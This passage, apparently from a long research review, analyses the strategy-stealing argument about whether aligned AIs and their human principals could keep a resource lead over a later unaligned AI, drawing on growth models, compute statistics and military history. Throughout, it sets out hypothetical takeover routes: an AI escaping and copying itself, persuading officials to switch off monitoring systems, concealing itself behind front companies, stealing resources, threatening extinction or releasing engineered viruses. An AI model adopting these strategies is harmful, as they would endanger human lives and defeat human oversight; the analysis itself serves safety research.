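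The incumbents' need to keep humans alive gives the newcomer options that they lack. It could release an engineered virus, and they could not usefully release one back, because a biological virus can't infect an AI. An aligned AI whose goal is to do whatever certain people would want after thinking about it also needs those people to survive, because they are its best source of information about what to do with the resources it gathers. The newcomer needs electricity and chips, which the incumbents could try to cut off, but unlike a person, it can store copies of itself in many places.

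Persuasion can have a similar effect without killing anybody. Since an aligned AI does what its principals want, anyone who changes what they want changes what it does. A new unaligned AI might convince a minister that her own country's AI was plotting against her, and she might switch off the system that would have caught the unaligned one. The aligned AIs can warn her, but they may not be able to persuade an AI with a fixed goal in return. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to strangers, but they would lose contact with the rest of the world, which most of them also value.

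Taylor's games have a fixed total, so they leave out threats to destroy things. Suppose a newcomer with 1% of the resources has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it tries, and demands a larger share in return for not trying. If it carried out the threat, the incumbents would lose an average of 9.9 of their 99 percentage points, so giving it five might seem worthwhile. They can't make an equivalent threat, because the newcomer has only its own 1% to lose and doesn't care about the rest. They could adopt a policy of refusing all such demands, and an AI that wants resources has a reason not to destroy itself along with the incumbents. Finnveden thought the outcome of such bargaining was unpredictable.

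Recklessness also works better for a small side. An AI with 1% of the future might accept a gamble that doubles its share but has a 10% chance of destroying everything, since 90% of 2% is 1.8%. If 99 other groups took the same gamble independently, the chance that the world survived all one hundred would be 0.9^100, or less than one in 30,000, so the other groups would do better to let the AI have its extra 1%. Christiano nevertheless thought recklessness was not a big deal, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident.

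### Spending on other things

People also use resources for things that bring no long-term influence, such as holidays, hospitals and grandchildren. An AI that cares only about the far future can invest everything in gaining influence. Suppose the AI has 1% of resources and invests all of it, while humans invest a tenth of their 99%. If influence is proportional to investment, the AI ends up with 1/10.9 of it, or about 9%. It would end up with about 2% if humans invested half, and slightly more than 50% if they invested only a hundredth.

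Christiano considered this a one-time advantage. He argued that strategy-stealing still works for the resources people devote to their long-term preferences, which start out as a smaller share but then grow as fast as the AI's, so a large head start would survive. If humans invested a tenth of their resources, a newcomer with a millionth of the world's resources would end up with about a hundred-thousandth. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the universe's potential value. This is a fair worry about a rival that starts with 1% of the world's resources, but less so about one that starts with a millionth.

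However, the advantage occurs only once if people put a fixed sum aside and leave it alone. If they spend part of their returns every year, they fall further behind every year. Suppose resources grow by 10% a year if their owner reinvests everything, and by 5% if the owner spends half of the growth. An AI that starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests everything would need about 99 years to catch up with humans who spend half of their growth. Starting from a millionth, it would need about three centuries. These are long periods by the standards of AI, but growth might be much faster than 10%, which would shorten them.

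*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal model of compounding growth. In it, aligned AIs give humans resources that a misaligned AI would keep for its own goal. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, any insufficiently aligned AI that has resources drives the human share down to or below a baseline level, even if the population also includes a well-aligned AI. The model strongly disfavours the early aligned AIs, because giving resources to humans slows their growth.

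The same paper also finds that a population of aligned AIs is stable if and only if the penalty a misaligned one can expect is at least as large as the share that aligned ones leave to humans. If aligned AIs gave people 30% of what they earned, a misaligned AI would have to expect to lose at least 30%. If the incumbents had an even chance of catching it, they would have to take away 60%. The model therefore agrees with Christiano's remark about majorities that resources alone don't protect their holders in the long run, but can if they are used to find and punish cheats.

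### An AI that only wants to destroy

Christiano's assumption concerns influence, and someone who wants everybody dead doesn't need influence afterwards. Dai pointed out that some people want this, for instance to end all suffering, and could build an AI with the same goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He thought this problem was similar to recklessness and human fragility, but perhaps worth listing separately.

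Different failures of the strategy-stealing assumption matter when an AI only wants to destroy. People's spending on holidays and hospitals matters much less, since the AI doesn't have to outgrow anyone and needs only enough resources for one successful attack. Human fragility matters much more, because the attack doesn't have to leave the AI in charge of a working economy. Permanently destroying the power grid would be enough, even if the AI were destroyed too. Copying the AI's strategy doesn't help, because giving more groups the ability to kill everyone makes no one safer.

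The arithmetic of the symmetry argument also fails. If a newcomer with 1% of the resources has a 30% chance of killing everyone, the holders of the other 99% can expect at most 70% of 99%, or about 69% of the future, even if they match the newcomer perfectly in every other respect. Taylor's theorem guarantees them 99% because no player in her games can shrink the total.

An AI that wants resources for itself may also find mass murder useful. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that killing all humans could increase an AI's power but not humanity's. The essay suggests that humans might copy the reasoning behind the plan instead of the plan itself, which would help the incumbents foresee an attack. Whether they could then block it depends on the offence–defence balance, because knowing how a bomb works, for example, doesn't necessarily help anyone survive it.

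### Attempts to make the assumption exact

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, reformulated strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI system or training method. His *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) examines whether a training method is equally good at producing AIs for every goal that people might want to give them. Because some goals are much harder to achieve than others, Hubinger compared an AI's performance with that of a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of all available actions, as ranked by the goal. An AI that does as well as a system picking from the best 1/1,024 has −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits of optimisation power, because halving the options ten times leaves 1/1,024 of them. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the number of bits varies little from goal to goal.

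His example was an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it, but is much better at making money for Google than at putting the world in a good state. Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money for Google, or competition might force him to, and his other values would lose out in the long run. The AI would be trying to obey him throughout. This matters for late newcomers because safety is harder to measure than profit. A company's AI might have 20 bits for raising sales and ten for guarding a water supply, and a newcomer skilled at sabotage would face only those ten.

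Hubinger's definition describes the incumbents' abilities, not a contest. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* models the contest directly and drops the symmetry between the two sides. A defender has some time to build defences, and an attacker then responds to them. This fits a late newcomer better than Taylor's games do, because the newcomer doesn't need to match the incumbents everywhere and can look for a gap in their defences.

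According to the thesis, a defensive AI must have at least all the capabilities an attacking AI would need to threaten humanity's existence, so with the same resources it could do the same damage. If this is right, a world safe from rogue AI must contain aligned systems that could destroy it, and those systems must stay aligned for as long as they defend it. Yet the thesis seems too strong for some defences. An air filter that removes nearly all particles works against viruses nobody has designed yet, and its maker doesn't have to know how to design one. The thesis is more convincing for a vaccine that has to be ready before the attack, because its maker has to work out which virus to expect.

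## How large the head start would be and whether it would grow

The strategy-stealing argument takes each side's share of the world's resources as given. The incumbents' share would depend on how much control people give them (premise 2) and whether their lead lasts (premise 3). Nobody can observe either yet, but figures from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the starting point and how fast it is changing.

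### What AI runs today

Many people use AI, but they let it control very little. OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Somebody who asks a chatbot to draft a contract still decides whether to sign it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observed in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people had passed a few choices to automated systems, such as those in product recommendation, trading and logistics, but that individual humans still guided most economic activity.

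AI's role in the economy also seems small so far when measured by revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, or about 0.04% of world output. But total investment in AI infrastructure was heading for nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

In security, the defenders do not always have the best AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A critic quoted in the article pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Premise 2 would have to hold for hospitals as well as technology companies.

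The head start looks largest in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But they rent much of it out, and use much of the rest to choose which advertisements and videos to show people. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's total. Later figures for those five developers in the AI Chip Users explorer add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). That is 38% of the world's total if about 16 million were in operation, as Epoch AI assumed in May. These estimates are tentative, and they count computing power that people use to build and run AI, not computing power that AI controls.

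A newcomer from the last section with 1% of the world's AI computing power would have about 160,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of Colossus 1, a giant data centre in Memphis. A newcomer with a millionth would have 16 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. A careless group of hobbyists would start closer to 16 chips. An unaligned AI inside one of the leading companies could start with far more, since OpenAI alone used about 11% of the world's total.

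### How soon others catch up

The frontier lag is the time between the most capable system reaching a level of ability and cheap or open systems reaching it. It is easiest to measure with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, change it, and remove its safeguards.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the strongest open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher increased the lag to six months. The previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true gap may be larger than any of these. Open models tend to do worse on private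 tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It published these results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results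 are better evidence of how the models rank than of how they would do against a well-guarded bank.

The lag may not stay this short. Two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The US government's counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months on its own index of hacking ability. The page also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

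AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. A few months is enough to find and fix many software flaws, if the people who run the software install the fixes. It isn't enough to build power stations with hardened controls or to fit air filters in every school. The incumbents wouldn't grow much in that time either. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a lag of four to seven months would multiply it by only 1.6 to 2.2. If the newcomer were a rival company following the same path a few months behind, the incumbents would outnumber it by about two to one.

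So a head start of 99 to 1, or a million to one, has to come from the difference in size between those who already own the world's computers and a newcomer that owns almost none, not from the lag alone. The head start can also build up before AI becomes dangerously capable, because people can use weaker aligned systems in hospitals and power grids for years beforehand. The newcomer may come much later than the lag implies, since a published model isn't a rogue AI until something goes wrong with it. It may also come sooner, since there is no lag if somebody steals the weights of the best model.

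### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why a lead in ability can last even though every particular ability spreads. Better chips and algorithms have quickly cut the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth as much.

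In their model, a developer who invests i dollars gets performance p = f(i), and f improves each year. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance requires less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they reach each new level before anyone else. By the time a hobbyist can train a system with some dangerous ability, a big company has a much better one. Big investors have also increased their spending faster than others and kept more of their algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

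This supports LeCun's expectation that bad actors will trail behind, but does not remove the danger. Suppose a system that could design a deadly virus cost $10 billion to train, and the cost fell a hundredfold every four years, as the GPT-3 example implies. It would cost $100 million after four years and $1 million after eight. The incumbents' best system would be far ahead by then, but that would help only if it could stop the virus. Pilz and colleagues noted that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxins designed with a somewhat weaker one.

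The lead in ability can also disappear if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest company can't do much better than a student. If an ability that matters in a conflict, such as finding every flaw in a given program, has a similar ceiling, the incumbents eventually lose their advantage in quality. They can still run more copies, which the paper counts as a defensive advantage.

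### The time to parity

If the incumbents have no lasting advantage in ability, how long they stay ahead depends on growth rates. Let R be their resources when the newcomer appears and r the newcomer's, and let g and g′ be the yearly growth rates of the incumbents and the newcomer. After t years the incumbents have R·e^(gt) and the newcomer has r·e^(g′t). These are equal when e^((g′ − g)t) = R/r, and taking logarithms gives the time to parity:

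T = ln(R/r) / (g′ − g)

Suppose the incumbents double their resources every six months, about as fast as OpenAI's computing power has grown, and the newcomer doubles every three months. Then g = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 and g′ = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77, so the difference is also about 1.39. A newcomer that starts with 1% of the resources against the incumbents' 99% catches up after 4.6/1.39, or about 3.3 years. One that starts with a millionth needs 13.8/1.39, or about ten years. A newcomer that grows only as fast as the incumbents never catches up, and one that grows more slowly falls further behind. The same formula gives the 99 years in the last section, for an AI that reinvests everything against humans who spend half of their growth.

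The size of the lead matters less than one might expect because the time newcomers need to catch up depends on its logarithm. In this example, a lead ten times as large gives the incumbents only 1.7 more years, while halving the difference between the growth rates doubles the time. Someone who wants the incumbents to stay ahead should therefore focus more on keeping newcomers from growing quickly than on enlarging the lead.

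Ten years of such growth is hard to believe. The incumbents alone would grow a millionfold, to 16 trillion H100-equivalents, which at about 700 watts each would use some 500 times as much power as humanity uses now. Chips will become more efficient, but not fast enough to make that figure realistic. Growth would slow down, probably for the incumbents first. Epoch AI calculated that two companies with 20% of the world's AI computing power, growing a third faster than the total, would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. After that, they couldn't grow faster than the chip industry. A small newcomer could, as long as it could get chips from somebody else. If the incumbents doubled their computing power only once a year while the newcomer still doubled its own every three months, the newcomer would catch up in 2.2 years if it started with 1% as much as they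 had, and in 6.6 years if it started with a millionth.

On the other hand, the formula leaves out enforcement by the incumbents. If a newcomer doubles every three months but the incumbents find and shut down half of its computers every three months, it doesn't grow at all. In the ten-year case, the newcomer spends more than six years below 1% of the total, which would give the incumbents a long time to find it, but it would also be easier to miss at that size.

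### What a rogue AGI would already own

Counting chips and dollars may understate what a newcomer starts with. AI risk researcher Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with fellow researcher Carl Shulman, illustrates this with an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and competes against it. Even if he can grow his money twice as fast, he needs 13 years to catch up, because he starts with 10,000 times less. But the fund's value lies largely in its trading strategies, which he knows, so he may have taken closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%.

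A rogue AGI is in a similar position, since it is the product. Xu imagined a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training an AGI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet and escapes. Alice could sell a copy of her weights to Alpha's competitor, Beta. Xu assumed that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times what she cost to train, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. He put the value of the weights to Beta at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. (Multiplying his assumptions gives an upper figure of $750 billion, so he seems to have left one of them out of that figure.) Powerful AI might account for much of the world economy, in which case its weights would be worth a sizeable part of the world's wealth.

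This reduces R/r in the formula. With the doubling times used above, an AI that starts 10,000 times smaller than the incumbents needs 6.6 years to match them, while one that starts ten times smaller needs 1.7 years. A commenter thought Xu had overvalued the weights, because two sellers can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he wasn't sure what would happen and had found no good data.

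The argument has a bigger problem when applied to a late newcomer. Alice is worth a trillion dollars because nobody else has anything like her. But newcomers are assumed to appear when powerful AI has become cheap, and Beta would not pay much for something it could download. A newcomer that had found a better algorithm would still have valuable knowledge, but selling it would help the incumbents catch up. The argument applies best to an unaligned AI that escapes from a leading company, so it is a warning about premise 1.

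### Growth by return, by attraction and by theft

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how fast a small fortune can grow. In estimating 13 years, Xu in effect assumed that the hedge fund doubles its money every year. A commenter calculated that if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, he would need nearly two centuries. But that calculation covers only returns on the employee's own capital. The commenter added that if other people choose to invest with the employee, it is easy to imagine growth much faster than yearly doubling. The large index funds gathered trillions of dollars with fairly small price advantages.

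Recent AI companies have grown in this way. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, doubling in less than two months. Epoch AI thought this almost certainly couldn't last, and Anthropic had willing customers and operated legally. Still, it makes a doubling time of three months less far-fetched. A newcomer posing as an ordinary business could also win customers if its service was better or cheaper. It would then control resources it didn't own, such as investors' money or clients' computers. The owners could take these back once they learned whom they were dealing with, so this kind of growth depends on concealment.

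Other commenters thought the whole comparison of resources was misleading because a newcomer can steal. Someone else may be spending money that belongs to a bank on paper. If theft adds to a newcomer's resources at a rate s, in proportion to its size, its growth rate becomes g′ + s. This shortens the time to parity, though the incumbents hardly notice the loss while the newcomer is small. A single large theft matters even more. A newcomer that started with a millionth of the world's resources and then stole 1% of them would skip more than six of the ten years.

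An unaligned AI could steal some resources more easily than others. It can copy software and weights, and the owner can't take the copies back. It could use stolen computing power only until somebody noticed and switched the machines off. Factories are harder still to steal, though a hacker might take over their controls. One commenter cited the small groups of conquistadors who overthrew large states as evidence that a small group can seize a larger group's resources.

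### Whether a lead grows by itself

So far both sides have grown at constant rates. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a lead widens without anyone trying to widen it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility for countries. AGI would let people turn output into more labour, since factories could make robots that build more factories, and so each round of growth could be faster than the last. In the simplest version, output follows

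Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose the incumbents start with 99 units, the newcomer with one, and k is such that the incumbents double in the first year. The newcomer would grow by about 0.5% in that year, and the ratio would rise from 99 to about 197. After 1.8 years it would be about 980. The equation gives infinite output after two years, so it has to fail before then, but a newcomer that lived by its own production would be hopelessly far behind.

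Forethought's main doubt about the argument was that technology spreads. The leader has to make new discoveries, while others can copy them or buy the products and reverse-engineer them. Forethought concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop this spread. Trade has a similar effect, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. In the short run, both effects help a newcomer, which can buy the incumbents' robots through a front company and grow as fast as their other customers. To turn their size into a widening lead, the incumbents would have to exclude the newcomer from trade, which they can't do until they identify it.

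The same piece considers whether one company could outgrow the world. Even a company with a monopoly on the best AI would need physical capital, such as factories and machines, and the world has about $400 trillion of it. A company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to pass that total before its monopoly ended, or once a month if the monopoly lasted nine months. A newcomer with $1 billion would need nineteen doublings. The estimate was that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, though a later note allowed that an explosion in AI software might make doubling much faster. If everyone's capital doubled once a year, the newcomer would have the same share of the total after nineteen years as at the start. The piece acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

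Unclaimed resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a side that was well ahead when it became possible to collect the rest might claim most of it. That side could then keep its lead without growing faster than everyone else. But if it left most of the energy unclaimed, a newcomer that got into space unnoticed could grow there without buying or stealing anything.

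### The danger of handing over control

The incumbents' head start requires people to hand AI a great deal of control, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is dangerous even if no AI ever tries to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that relies on income tax has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, that government could rely on taxes on AI companies instead and would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

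They expect competition to drive the change. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose to one that lets AI decide, and investors will prefer a company that can copy its workforce for the price of computing power. This is a reason to think premise 2 will come true, at least in the economy. It also means that people may give up control even if it's a bad idea.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say over where the economy goes. In the harsher one, people struggle to afford food because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. People could vote for protection, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Aligning each AI with its owner's intentions would not prevent this, because a company's perfectly obedient AI would lobby for the company. Kulveit and colleagues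 emphasise that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. A philosophical critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The argument about incumbents doesn't answer this objection, because it covers only whether a newcomer could win. Incumbents that had pushed people aside might defeat every newcomer, and people would be no better off. But aligned AI might do more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Citizens with their own capable AI advisers could see what was happening and organise earlier. They could also keep control of some areas, for instance by letting AI defend computer networks while people decide taxes, elections and the use of force.

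However, keeping people in charge could erase a head start by slowing growth. Suppose one country keeps people in charge and doubles its output every eight months, while a rival hands everything over to AI and doubles its output every six. By the parity formula, the rival would overtake the careful country in under seven years, even if the careful country started ten times larger.

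## Resource leads in military and economic history

In war and in business, weaker sides have often beaten stronger ones without first catching up. The parity formula leaves out this possibility. Political scientists have counted how often weaker sides win wars, and economists have studied how long nations and companies stay ahead. None of these cases involves AI, but they are the best available evidence on whether those who start with more resources usually keep their lead.

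### Wars between unequal sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger than the other. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, he halved their figure, and he included a war if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's. His longer 2005 book of the same title covered 200 such wars up to 2003, and the stronger side won 71.5% of them.

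The stronger side's success rate in these wars fell steadily, however, from 88.2% between 1800 and 1849 to 79.5% between 1850 and 1899, 65.1% between 1900 and 1949, and 48.8% between 1950 and 1999.

Multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates how lopsided the wars were. On this measure, the United States outpowered North Vietnam by 49 to 1, but it had only about ten times as many people and ten times as many soldiers. If the incumbents had 99 times a newcomer's population and 99 times its forces, the ratio would be about 4,900 to 1.

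In Arreguín-Toft's data, the weaker side could also win by staying unconquered until the enemy gave up, as North Vietnam did against the United States. He assumed that the stronger side was the attacker, which was usually true, and counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for it. A newcomer that only wanted to survive in hiding might succeed in a similar way, but one that wanted to rule the world would have to conquer a much stronger opponent, and the 48.8% figure is little evidence of its chances of doing that.

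Arreguín-Toft thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war or bombing cities, tries to break the enemy's will. When both sides chose the same kind, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they chose different kinds, the weaker side won 63% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. North Vietnam's regular units lost badly to American firepower in pitched battles, so it shifted more effort to guerrilla war, where a long conflict favored it.

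He explained the stronger side's decline by the spread of guerrilla methods after Mao Zedong's victory in China. By his own figures, this seems to be only a small part of the explanation. The share of wars with mismatched strategies rose from 5.9% in the early nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. If the success rates for each kind of war had stayed the same, that shift would have lowered the stronger side's overall success rate by about six percentage points, but it actually fell by 39. Something else must have mattered more, perhaps nationalism or the spread of modern small arms, both of which he considered.

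The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier argued that strong states lose small wars because they have less at stake. This would favour incumbents whose principals face extinction, provided they recognise the danger in time. Arreguín-Toft objected that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as the United States did in Vietnam, and lose anyway.

### How well resources predict victory

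Other researchers have tried to predict the winner from each side's resources, with poor results. Stephen Biddle wrote in *Military Power* (2004) that the standard measures of military capability were "no better than coin flips" at predicting outcomes. The closest forecast of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War was more than twice the actual number, and most were more than ten times too high. Shawn Woodford, in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), found no empirical support for the familiar military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

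Biddle's explanation was that armies differ in how well they use what they have. Since about 1918, an army has had to hide, spread out and move in small groups under covering fire, or modern weapons destroy it before its numbers matter. Many armies never master this. The incumbents could have the same problem. A government might own thousands of times as many chips as a newcomer, but have no practised way to use them to defend its hospitals and power stations within a day.

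His theory covers armies fighting over territory. It excludes guerrilla war and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't apply to the attacks that worry Yudkowsky most.

Resources can also predict the outcomes of conflicts better than a coin flip. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) confirmed that the usual ratio of capabilities was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. But applying machine learning to the same underlying data improved the predictions by an order of magnitude, so resources evidently mattered, though not in simple proportion. *Measuring Military Might* (Wilson Quarterly, 2010) described political scientist Michael Beckley's research on 381 battles since 1900, in which income per person was the best single predictor of success. That favours the incumbents, who would presumably be rich as well as numerous.

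The record of wars may also understate the value of resources because a side that knows it is hopelessly outmatched often gives in without fighting. The wars that do happen therefore tend to be those in which the weaker side saw some chance. A later unaligned AI that expected people to delete it would have no reason to give in, so more of its fights might be hopeless.

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argued that analysts should subtract what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people from its gross resources, and found that the net figure better predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes. Measuring net resources makes early aligned AIs look weaker, because they have people to look after, while a newcomer can put everything into the fight. They could probably cut some of that spending in an emergency, but not much of the spending on food.

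Incumbents with more resources than a newcomer would also need time to use them. The side with more military resources won the Second World War. Drawing on that war, Harrison (2014), in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict*, found that richer countries could supply far more troops and equipment than poorer ones, but needed time to make their advantage count. Germany defeated France, a rich country with rich allies, in six weeks, but those allies went on to win the war. If a newcomer's attack could finish within weeks and left no allies to carry on, the incumbents' factories might hardly matter.

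### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a different kind of lead between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had saved Soviet scientists time by passing them details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

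Some Americans argued for using the country's nuclear monopoly while it lasted, by threatening or even attacking the Soviet Union. The government instead proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had few bombs at first, and a war would have exposed western Europe to the Soviet army.

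The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one throughout the American nuclear monopoly, but this didn't prolong the monopoly. The Soviet Union could build one kind of weapon without matching American output, as long as it gathered enough uranium, engineers and stolen documents. A later unaligned AI would be in a similar position if it could acquire some decisive ability with a fixed amount of resources.

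The United States survived losing its nuclear monopoly because Soviet leaders wanted to stay alive and American bombs could still kill them. Deterrence would be less reliable against an AI with copies in many places, and useless against one that didn't mind dying.

### Conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts) makes the best-known historical argument against relying on resources, using the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

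Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned with allies and took it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

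Kokotajlo thought the Europeans' technology was better, but not by enough to explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, despite knowing the country far better. He guessed that experience made the difference. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century. The people they attacked had never met this sort of enemy. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might take over with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, perhaps by advising one human faction against another.

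In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett objected that the main cause was disease. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe killed a large part of the American population, including an Inca emperor and his heir, whose deaths led to the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Barnett thought people should worry about AIs that design pandemics, not AIs with slightly better strategy.

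Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90% loss would have left the American empires about a thousand times stronger than the invaders, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett replied that an empire that loses nine-tenths of its people loses much more than nine-tenths of its strength, because nobody knows who is in command. Kokotajlo believed the early losses were closer to half, and noted that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and won over the city of Tlaxcala. He added a caveat to the post limiting his claim to times of chaos, but removed the caveat after reading three books on the subject. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he stood by his overall view.

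Cortés's native allies seem to me to weaken the comparison more than the disease does. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spanish made up about 1% or less of their own army, which was roughly similar in size to the one it defeated. Cortés's achievement was to start a rebellion among people who hated Aztec rule and to end up in charge of it. Robert Clive did much the same for the East India Company at Plassey in 1757, where the commander of the opposing army had secretly agreed to change sides.

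A newcomer could copy the Spanish strategy of recruiting local allies only if large groups wanted to see the incumbents fall. Countries that aligned AI had left poor, or that feared a rival's AI more than an unfamiliar one, might accept help from a system they didn't understand. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, but their Spanish allies later broke promises to them. The conquest of Mexico is therefore better evidence about whether the incumbents would stay united than about the value of resources.

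Kokotajlo denied picking unusual cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But adventurers often failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. An estimate of a newcomer's chances would have to include these expeditions and allow for repeated attempts, since the Aztecs could have defeated one expedition and still fallen to a later one.

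### Nations over centuries

Leads between whole societies can last for centuries. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies were in use in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next. Technology in 1500 also strongly predicted income today, though the link from 1000 BC is less certain. They explained this with a model in which people who already use many technologies find it easier to adopt new ones. For instance, a society with metal tools and writing finds it easier to learn printing.

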